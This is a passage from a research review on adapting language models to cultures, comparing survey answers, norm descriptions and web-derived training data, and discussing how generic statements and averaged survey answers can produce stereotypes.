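Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, ran a similar test with descriptive text. Their method, CLCA, trains a model on simulated conversations. They adapted invented social scenes to five cultures and added new scenes based on written norms, some from the Cultural Atlas, which is also NormAd's source. A large Llama model played both characters, each with a private goal. GPT-4 then discarded the poor conversations, leaving 69 to 143 for each culture.

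A model then wrote down what the speaker intended at each turn and, where relevant, which cultural expectation explained it. In one conversation, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall offers to walk a 45-year-old tourist to the toilets. The note explains the offer as the respect Chinese people customarily show to someone older. The training data therefore include both a situation and a written norm meant to explain it.

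Liu and colleagues tested the models on 44 questions from the WVS. For each culture, the models answered as 1,000 real respondents, using details such as their age and occupation. The researchers measured how far the models' answers were from people's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k)),

where P(k) is the share of the model's responses that chose answer k and Q(k) is the share of people who did. Identical distributions score 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with different training data.

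| Training data | Distance from people's answers | Individual answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6 |
| Social conversations and intentions (CLCA) | 0.511 | 39.7 |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5 |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2 |
| Conversations about Wikipedia articles on national cultures | 0.601 | 32.4 |
| Role-play about foods, festivals and similar topics | 0.613 | 31.5 |
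| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6 |
| Longer conversations about mathematics | 0.604 | 31.6 |

Turning Wikipedia articles into conversations had almost no effect, so the conversational format alone is not enough. But the speakers in these conversations only exchanged facts and wanted nothing from each other, so the conversations differed from the social ones in form as well as source. The experiment did not test social conversations based on Wikipedia, such as a quarrel between a father and a son written from a passage about family customs.

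Differences of about 0.02 may mean very little, because short conversations about mathematics moved Llama nearly two thirds as far towards people's answers as the social conversations alone did, while longer ones did not help. The full method's improvement of 0.090 is much larger, and neither the conversations nor the intentions produced it alone. NormAd's examples also combine a situation with a rule and an explanation, which may be part of why they helped Llama.

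The benefit depended on the model, as it did in the comparison of survey answers, Wikipedia and NormAd. CLCA improved six of the seven models, though Mistral's distance from people's answers fell only from 0.608 to 0.603. The distance for the seventh model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, rose from 0.482 to 0.488. Even without training, it was closer to people's answers than Llama was after training.

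### Changing the format but not the source

The clearest test of format involves no training. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, put the same survey information into prompts in different forms. They used answers to five WVS questions on each of 13 topics for 18 countries, and kept the remaining questions for testing. Some prompts contained the questions with the most common answers. Others contained norms that a language model had written from those answers, such as the statement that most Americans believe in life after death. In another version, the model wrote the norms from memory, given only the country and the topic.

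The scores below measure how close a model came to each country's most common answers, with 100 as a perfect match. All three models are small reasoning models from 2025.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 61.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey questions and answers | 60.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Norms written from memory | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Norms written from survey answers | 61.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

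Norms based on the survey beat the raw answers by 1.0 to 3.8 points, so the format mattered. They also beat norms written from memory by 0.5 to 1.8 points, so the survey answers contributed too. All these differences are small. The raw answers made two of the models worse, perhaps because a model has to infer what an answer about one subject implies about another.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest model. Its score rose from 65.6 to 66.0 when they trained it on the raw answers, and to 66.9 when they had it reason with the written norms while preparing its training examples.

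In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger differences when they used norms as a standard for judging a model's replies. They selected 62 WVS questions on which countries disagreed, and combined each country's most common answer with the topic to form a statement. One statement for Turkey is that work should come first even if it means less spare time. They then sorted the questions by subject into eight groups.

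During training, the model wrote several replies to each question. GPT-4o mini compared each reply with the relevant norms and gave it +1 if it supported at least one of them, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. The training method turns each reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same small Qwen model to copy the survey answers in CultureLLM's data. Both versions used the same 500 questions per country, but the version trained with rewards never saw CultureLLM's answers.

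This table averages the published scores for nine countries. The second column of figures gives the distance from Geert Hofstede's national scores, which describe cultures along six dimensions. The last column gives F1 on almost the same tests that Adilazuarda and colleagues used.

| Training | Match with WVS answers | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | F1 on message tests |
|---|---|---|---|
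| None | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Copying answers, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| Norms as rewards, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| Copying answers, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| Norms as rewards, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

Using the survey for rewards raised F1 by about six points more than training the model to copy the survey's answers. This is strong evidence that survey data can help with tasks such as spotting offensive messages. Copying sometimes did better, though, for example on the message tests for Bangladesh, Germany and the United States when one model was used for all countries.

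But Zhao and colleagues changed the training method along with the format. A model rewarded for its own replies may learn more than one trained to copy examples, whatever the data format. The norms also came from 62 questions, while the survey answers came from 50. Rewarding a model for matching the raw survey answers would have shown how much the written norms added.

One of their examples suggests why the copied answers were less useful. They asked models trained for Iraq whether someone who had cut all ties with their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model trained with rewards said yes and cited the importance of family in Iraq. The model trained to copy answers had chosen Iraq's most common answer to the related survey questions, but when asked for advice it listed considerations on both sides. But the rewards also favoured a definite answer, so the reply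 that sounded more Iraqi may simply have been less cautious.

Survey-style training can affect how models judge concrete situations, as Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They studied personal values, not cultures, and chose the ratings themselves instead of collecting them from people. They gathered 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values and trained models to rate statements about one value 1 out of 6, the lowest rating, while leaving the other ratings unchanged. They then showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured whether the verdicts shifted as expected for someone who cares less about that value.

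The verdicts shifted in the expected direction by an average of 5.1 points for Falcon 3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen 3. Conformity was the clearest failure, because the models learned to rate it lower but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "obey", "follow" and "respect", and suspected that this wording caused the failure.

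They had GPT-4o rewrite these statements to describe what a person actively does, while keeping the value the same. The shift then became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0 to 3.6 points. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite way weakened their effect in every model. The wording of a survey item can therefore determine whether a model applies it to a situation. This matters for deference to elders, which people often describe in terms of obedience and restraint.

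### Matching the format of the test

A developer who knows what task the model will perform can write the training data in that task's format. Zhang and colleagues' system, CultureManager, does this. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture, some general and some related to the task, and a search program retrieves and summarizes web pages. GPT-4o then turns the summaries into labelled examples of the task. One example, for a test of gender bias in Chinese, is a short paragraph about rural parents who put their sons' education before their daughters'.

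The researchers made about 1,000 examples per culture and trained a separate adapter on each set. The table shows Llama 3.1's average F1 on two tests for each culture. "Task examples" means training on data from the test task, and the WVS columns use CultureLLM's paraphrased questions.

| Culture | Untrained | Prompt | Task examples | WVS, own culture | WVS, all cultures | Web pages in task format |
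|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 46.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

CultureManager did best for four of the five cultures, but a prompt alone scored within a point of it in Arabic, and training on task examples did slightly better in Spanish. The prompt was not particularly suitable, since it had the model answer as a married, upper-middle-class man of 50 whatever the message was about. With a much larger Llama model, the prompt again nearly matched CultureManager in Arabic (67.2 against 67.6) but scored far lower in Bengali (18.2 against 50.7).

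CultureManager differs from the WVS training in both source and format, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. The detailed results suggest that format matters more. Most of the large gain in Chinese came from spam detection, where the score rose from 43.3 to 63.5, and spam has little to do with cultural values. On the Chinese test of gender bias, CultureManager scored about the same as training on WVS data from all five cultures (35.6 and 35.5). When Zhang and colleagues used only general queries about each culture but kept the task format, the results were about as good in every language except Spanish, so the choice of web pages apparently mattered less than the format of the examples.

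Task examples also have the right format, but training on them usually did worse than CultureManager. The cultural content from the web might explain the difference, but so might the balance of labels. CultureManager creates equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the original data are often lopsided. For example, the Bengali threat test has 70 threats among 999 messages. A model trained on similar data may learn to flag very little, which lowers its F1.

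Survey answers may still be useful as a first stage of training. Zhang and colleagues also trained models first on the WVS, then on the examples in the task format. For four of the five cultures, this worked better than either kind of training alone. The models may have learned something from the survey that they could use once they had learned the format, or they may have benefited from the extra training itself.

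A second set of tests asked whether statements about life in a country were true. For these tests, CultureManager wrote its examples as true-or-false questions and trained a Qwen model on them. The model scored 60.7 for Korea, compared with 49.2 for the best WVS training, but for Spain it scored 66.7, compared with 68.2 for WVS training on all cultures. A developer who wants a general chatbot can't match the format so closely, because users may ask anything.

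### When training and testing share a source

A model can do well on a test because its training data and the test come from the same source. CLCA's conversations may have taught models some of the findings of the survey used to test them, as well as the social norms they build on. Liu and colleagues gave the role-playing model a summary of where each culture falls on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on WVS answers. The summary described Germany, for instance, as strongly inclined to self-expression and moderately secular. GPT-4 generated the conversations about Wikipedia articles through a different procedure, without that summary, which may partly explain why they failed.

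In CultureRL, the WVS supplied the norms, the training questions and one of the three tests. In a further comparison, GPT-4o used each country's WVS norms to choose between replies to open-ended questions. For most countries, it preferred the replies of the model trained with rewards. This shows that the model followed the survey's majority answers, but not that people in Iraq or Turkey would find its replies appropriate. The message tests are more independent of the survey, so the improvement on them is more convincing.

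PLURAL's test uses different respondents and a different theory of culture, so memorizing survey answers would not be enough to pass it. Training and testing still overlap, because GPT-5 Mini was one of three models that wrote the training examples and it also scored the trained models' responses. Agarwal and colleagues found that its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models. The choices of people in India and Japan further support the results without relying on any model's judgement.

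Testing a model on unused questions from the survey it was trained on is sensible if the aim is to reproduce a population's answers. But it is a poor way to decide whether surveys or descriptive text make better training data, because it gives the survey-trained model an advantage.

### What the comparisons have in common

The studies change different things at once:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
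|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: survey respondents or invented characters | Format, amount of data | Source | Error cut by 18.1 or 7.0 per cent |
| Liu and colleagues: social or Wikipedia conversations | Model, conversational format | Source, purpose of the conversation | Only social conversations helped |
| Wang and colleagues: written norms or raw answers | Survey | Format | Norms better by 1.0 to 3.8 points |
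| Zhao and colleagues: norms as rewards or copied answers | Survey, training questions | Format, training method | Rewards better by about 6 F1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: web pages or survey answers | Model, approximate amount of data | Source, format | Web pages usually better |

None of these studies tests survey answers, Wikipedia and norm descriptions in more than one format each. Wang and colleagues come closest, with two sources of norms and two ways of presenting the survey, but their second source is what a model learned in training. The most useful comparison still to be done is to run passages from Wikipedia and the Cultural Atlas through PLURAL's two stages and compare the results with those from survey respondents in the same countries.

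Such a study would also need a version in which the language model writing the scenarios is given only the country's name. Every method here that rewrites survey answers or web pages as situations relies on a language model to supply details, reasons or judgements. If scenarios written from the name "Jordan" worked as well as those written from Jordanians' answers, the training would mostly pass on what the larger model had already learned about Jordan.

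## Stereotyping and norms applied too widely

A model stereotypes when it applies what it has learned about a group to one member of that group, regardless of what it knows about that person. Rewriting survey answers or norms as realistic stories doesn't prevent this, because a story can repeat an overgeneralisation in its source material. Descriptive text encourages stereotypes by leaving out how many people a statement applies to. Surveys contain that information, but developers lose it when they train on a country's average answer.

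### Generics in descriptive text

Encyclopedia articles and norm descriptions are full of sentences like "Egyptians value modest dress". Linguists call such a sentence a *generic*, a statement about a group that doesn't specify how many members it covers. Generics are hard to refute. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". Similarly, someone who meets an Egyptian with no interest in modest dress can still believe that Egyptians value it.

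In *Generics and the Structure of the Mind*, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie (2007) points out that people accept generics such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although very few mosquitoes do. She argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which children use before they master words such as "most" and which doesn't rely on counting cases. Some examples are enough if a property is characteristic of a kind, so people accept "birds lay eggs" although male birds don't. People need even fewer examples if the property is dangerous, as long as they assume that the other members of the kind are disposed to have it too. A handful of violent incidents can therefore persuade people that a whole nationality is violent.

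People need little evidence to accept a generic statement but draw strong conclusions from one, as Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman showed in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). People often judged it true that "lorches", an invented animal, have purple feathers when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had them. But when people were simply told that lorches have purple feathers, they took this to mean nearly all lorches. Similarly, an editor could write "Egyptians value modest dress" based on a narrow majority, and readers would think it meant almost all Egyptians.

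People also accept generic sentences about a group more easily when they describe a distinctive property. According to *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, people may accept "Germans eat sauerkraut" because Germans eat more of it than other nations do, but reject "Germans are right-handed", which is true of far more Germans. NormAd's instructions asked for conduct that other cultures would find inappropriate, so its rules mostly describe distinctive conduct, which may not be common within the culture.

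Generics can also spread *essentialism*, the belief that members of a category share a deep, usually inborn nature that makes them alike. Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek tested this in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012). They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of "Zarpies", an invented group whose members varied in age, sex and ethnicity. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard generics developed more essentialist beliefs about the group. In another experiment, the researchers led some parents to essentialise Zarpies, and these parents then used more generics when talking to their children about them. *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) treats such findings as evidence that people learn from one another to essentialise nationality, race and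 religion.

Generics about customs may be less harmful than generics about biology. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics about either biological or cultural properties to describe an invented group to 240 American children aged four to nine. Children aged six and over attributed the cultural properties to upbringing and the biological ones to an essence, while younger children attributed both to upbringing. A child who hears that Egyptians value modest dress may therefore conclude that Egyptians learn to value it. But the children assumed that the properties were not accidental, so a generic can produce a stereotype without a belief that the property is inborn.

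These experiments tested people, and a language model may not draw the same inferences. However, a model trained on generics learns to write them, and the people who read its answers are susceptible to all of these effects.

### The same stereotype from a survey

Suppose 60 per cent of adults in a country think people should dress modestly in public and 40 per cent disagree. The table shows what a model would learn from three kinds of training data.

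| Training data | What the model learns to answer |
|---|---|
| Norm description: "People there value modest dress" | "Yes", with no sign of how many disagree |
| Survey average, turned into "agree" in every example | "Yes", with near certainty |
| Each respondent's own answer | "Yes" with a probability of 60 per cent |

The survey average, which CultureLLM used, is no more informative than a generic statement. Both leave two people in five out of the training data.

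Common ways of scoring models can even reward the stereotype. Suppose a researcher compares a model's answers with those of individual respondents. A model that always answers "yes" matches 60 per cent of them. A model that answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time, at random, matches only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

or 52 per cent. The second model represents the country perfectly and gets the lower score.

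### ScopeBench

*ScopeBench* tests a different kind of overgeneralisation, in which a model applies a norm to people outside the culture that holds it. It classes 975 of its 3,323 norms as universal, such as the prohibition of torture, and the other 2,348 as specific to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

The researchers took the universal norms from human rights treaties, medical ethics codes, theories of values, and datasets for testing the ethics and safety of AI. About 46 per cent of these norms come from two datasets, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, which contain moral judgements mainly from English-speaking crowd workers. For the specific norms, the researchers asked long-term residents of each country to describe behaviour that outsiders might not know about, and added norms from existing collections. A quarter of the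 specific norms come from Indonesia and Russia, and none come from Jordan.

The paper defines a universal norm as one that binds everyone, but the prompt given to the models defines it as one that applies in most societies. A norm can meet one definition but not the other, since a society may practise torture even though nobody ought to.

Three people reviewed the proposed label for each candidate norm, and the researchers kept the norm if at least two agreed with the label. This removed 1,022 of the 4,345 candidates. The researchers describe these as cases the reviewers could not resolve, but three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so most reviewers must have rejected the label in each case. Many of the borderline cases concerned hospitality, respect within families, or religious rules about food, where a local custom expresses a widely shared value. For example,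 most societies expect some respect for older people, but they differ over who must stand up, who speaks first and whether an adult needs a parent's permission. ScopeBench therefore leaves out many of the norms whose scope is hardest to judge.

The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer versions have since replaced. They showed each model a set of norms and asked whether each norm was universal or specific. No model called more than 7.6 per cent of the specific norms universal. Some models made the opposite mistake much more often. GPT-4.1 called 70 per cent of the universal norms specific, while Llama 4 Scout did so with only 0.2 per cent.

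Models applied norms too widely much more often when the researchers asked about one country at a time. For each specific norm, they asked each model about four countries separately: the norm's own country, another in the same region and two from elsewhere. The table gives the percentages for five models. "People" refers to two trained annotators who judged 100 norms, with a third settling their disagreements.

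| | Called a specific norm universal | Linked it to at least one wrong country | Did not link it to the right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 21.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| People | not reported | 8 | not reported |

The middle column is misleading on its own because a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly does this. Llama 4 Maverick scores worst on wrong countries but nearly best on right ones, so the models differ largely in how readily they answer "yes".

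Some of the errors may be correct answers, because ScopeBench lists only one correct country for each norm and neighbours often share customs. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that links the rule to both China and Japan is right, but its answer of Japan is marked wrong. Shared customs between neighbours can't explain all the errors, though. Llama 4 Maverick linked 24.7 per cent of the norms to the wrong country in the same region, but it also linked 21.4 per cent to at least one of the two countries from other regions.

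In the last test, GPT-5.5 turned each norm into a false statement, and the other models judged whether it was accurate. GPT-5.5 marked an answer as harmful if the model accepted the statement or corrected it wrongly. When the statement presented a local custom as a rule for everyone, between 1.8 and 17.1 per cent of answers were marked harmful. When it moved the custom to another country in the same region, the range was 41.2 to 70.9 per cent. When it presented a universal norm as one country's custom, the range was 44.3 to 86.5 per cent.

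Two judges from other companies largely agreed with GPT-5.5, but the instructions for all three described the statement as inaccurate. If GPT-5.5 moved the chopstick rule from China to Japan and a model correctly called the new statement accurate, its answer would be labelled harmful. Many of the answers labelled harmful may therefore be right, or only slightly wrong.

The results suggest that models rarely mistake a local custom for a universal rule but are less reliable at identifying which countries share it. They don't show how models treat people within a country, because ScopeBench assigns each specific norm to a whole country. A model could assume that every Egyptian cares about modest dress and still make no errors on the benchmark.

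### Measuring stereotypes after cultural training

Few experiments have measured whether training on cultural data makes a model stereotype more. Sahu and colleagues came closest. They found that extra training on cultural samples didn't change the score on BBQ, a stereotype test, but BBQ's original questions concern stereotypes familiar in the United States. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that culturally fine-tuned models had 18 per cent fewer "cultural failures", but its test combines helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so a model could improve on it and still stereotype.

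A stereotype in one country may be unknown in another. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) gives the example of a text that portrays southern Italians as unwilling to work. By the paper's definition, this text contains no stereotype for the United States, because the belief isn't common there. To measure stereotyping automatically, researchers would need a separate list of stereotypes for each country.

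There is more evidence on whether training removes differences between people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models details of other respondents, such as country, age, sex and education, and had them answer 31 questions as those people. The table shows the results before and after training. "Difference between countries" is the average gap between the answers of people from different countries, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 100 (opposite answers).

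| Model | Difference between countries | Majority answers (%) | Options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41 → 48 | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41 → 58 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42 → 57 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41 → 56 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39 → 52 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40 → 55 | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50 | 3.6 |

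Training brought the models' answers closer to those of the people they were imitating, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but mainly by making the models give the same answer for nearly everyone. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54 per cent of real respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. That answer is wrong for most people, but seldom by much, because it is in the middle of the scale. The trained models did badly at imitating people with unusual views. For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training.

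Here a single model trained on all 14 countries almost stopped distinguishing between them, whereas ordinary national stereotyping would exaggerate the differences between, for example, Nigerians and New Zealanders. The result is still worrying because Zhang and colleagues trained on individual answers rather than averages and made sure that the answers varied, so keeping dissenters in the data was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

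One possible reason is that the models were set to give their most probable answer. A model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would then say "yes" every time. The researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option with the real shares. They also tested only ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to methods such as PLURAL's, which turns individual respondents' answers into advice. No comparable experiment has measured the effect of training on Wikipedia or norm descriptions.

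### The objection from anthropology

Orlowski and colleagues argue that treating culture as a checklist of facts about nations turns it into static stereotypes, and they would not expect better survey data or more careful norm descriptions to solve the problem. They see culture as something people do together that stays complicated at every scale, so dividing a country into regions, and regions into villages, never reaches a group simple enough for a list. They also think people know much of their culture only through practice and can't fully put it into words. If so, both survey respondents and encyclopedia editors leave out part of it.

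Under one proposal, a culturally appropriate answer must meet three conditions. The model must represent a limited context that suits its purpose, it must be able to express more than surface facts, and its answer must fit the cultural cues in the user's message. By this standard, a model can't be culturally aligned in general, because only a particular answer to a particular person can be appropriate.

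One could reply that any usable system has to simplify. Orlowski and colleagues accept this, since the narrow contexts they recommend are also simplifications. Yao and colleagues go further and call cultural communities a "necessary intermediate unit" between one standard for everyone and a separate profile for each user. They point out that detailed profiles require a lot of resources, and that even a complete record of a person's preferences wouldn't show how others expect that person to behave. The woman in Amman, for example, may know what she wants and still need to know how her relatives will react.

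How much simplification is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a visitor to Delhi eats with the right hand and the host doesn't care, no harm is done. If a model assumes that a Jordanian woman's parents will forbid her to go abroad, she may turn down a job that they would have been happy for her to take. A rule about a whole nation is acceptable in the first case but not in the second, even if it is equally accurate in both.

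### Possible remedies

The simplest improvement is to name the people who hold a norm. "Many older people in rural Upper Egypt expect modest dress" is harder to misapply than "Egyptians value modest dress". CultureAtlas already has fields for details such as region, age and religion. But the writer needs evidence about that specific group, which often doesn't exist, and a narrower group can be stereotyped as easily as a nation.

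Developers could also attach proportions from surveys, such as "About 60 per cent of adults there think people should dress modestly", to show users that disagreement is normal. But this may change people's expectations less than it seems. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* cites research on whether people expect a particular lawyer to be greedy. Agreement with the generic "lawyers are greedy" predicted this expectation better than people's estimates of how many lawyers are greedy. A user could therefore remember the 60 per cent figure and still think of the country as one where people dress modestly. Since people find generics more convincing when the trait is distinctive, it might help to add that many people in other countries think the same.

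Proportions show how many people disagree but not why, so to record dissent properly, a dataset needs the minority's answers and reasons, as Re3Culture has for individuals within each culture. *ScopeBench* publishes its reviewers' votes, but only 85 of the norms it kept have a dissenting vote, because the researchers discarded every norm that most reviewers disputed. Those norms would have been the most useful for teaching a model to be cautious. Three votes per norm also can't show how opinion divides in a country. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model may ignore recorded dissent unless developers also change how they train and score the model.

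Members of a community can catch mistakes that outsiders miss, such as the CultureAtlas label according to which Indians don't mix rice with chutney. But if they have to pick what is distinctive, as Yao and colleagues' participants did, the result can exaggerate differences between cultures, as NormAd probably does. Insiders can also misjudge one another's views, as the young men in Riyadh did on women working. Reviewers from several generations, regions and religions would help more than a larger number from the same university.

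A model can avoid some assumptions by asking the user, but it has to use the answer. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models answered in the right units of measurement when conversations contained varying numbers of clues about the user's background. The models could infer the background and recall the local convention, but often failed to apply it unless the prompt took them through the steps in order. The way they interpreted expressions of time and quantity by default wasn't culturally neutral and sometimes matched the country where the developer was based, so a model that responds without asking is still making assumptions.

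Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models predict the survey answers of 1,000 people from profiles of details such as age, education and occupation. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. This figure ranged from 55 to 83 per cent in five of the models, including GPT-5.1, while the equivalent for real people is about 50 per cent. The result is weaker evidence of stereotyping than the title suggests, because someone who knows only a stranger's age and education can hardly do better than guess what is typical.

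When the researchers replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, the figure for GPT-5.1 fell from 81 to 32 per cent. But its answers didn't get closer to people's real answers. The average correlation was 0.61 with a profile, 0.54 to 0.57 with a conversation, and 0.58 with no information. The conversations made the model rely less on the group but gave it little information about the individual, perhaps because a chat about investments reveals little about someone's views on religion or family.

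Asking users directly about their situation should work better, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. A model could ask the woman in Amman what her parents have said about the job and how much their approval matters to her, instead of guessing from her nationality. Questions help less when the user wants to learn a custom. A visitor who asks how to greet an older host in Amman can't supply the answer, so the model needs a description of the norm, preferably one that mentions that some hosts won't mind if a visitor doesn't follow it.
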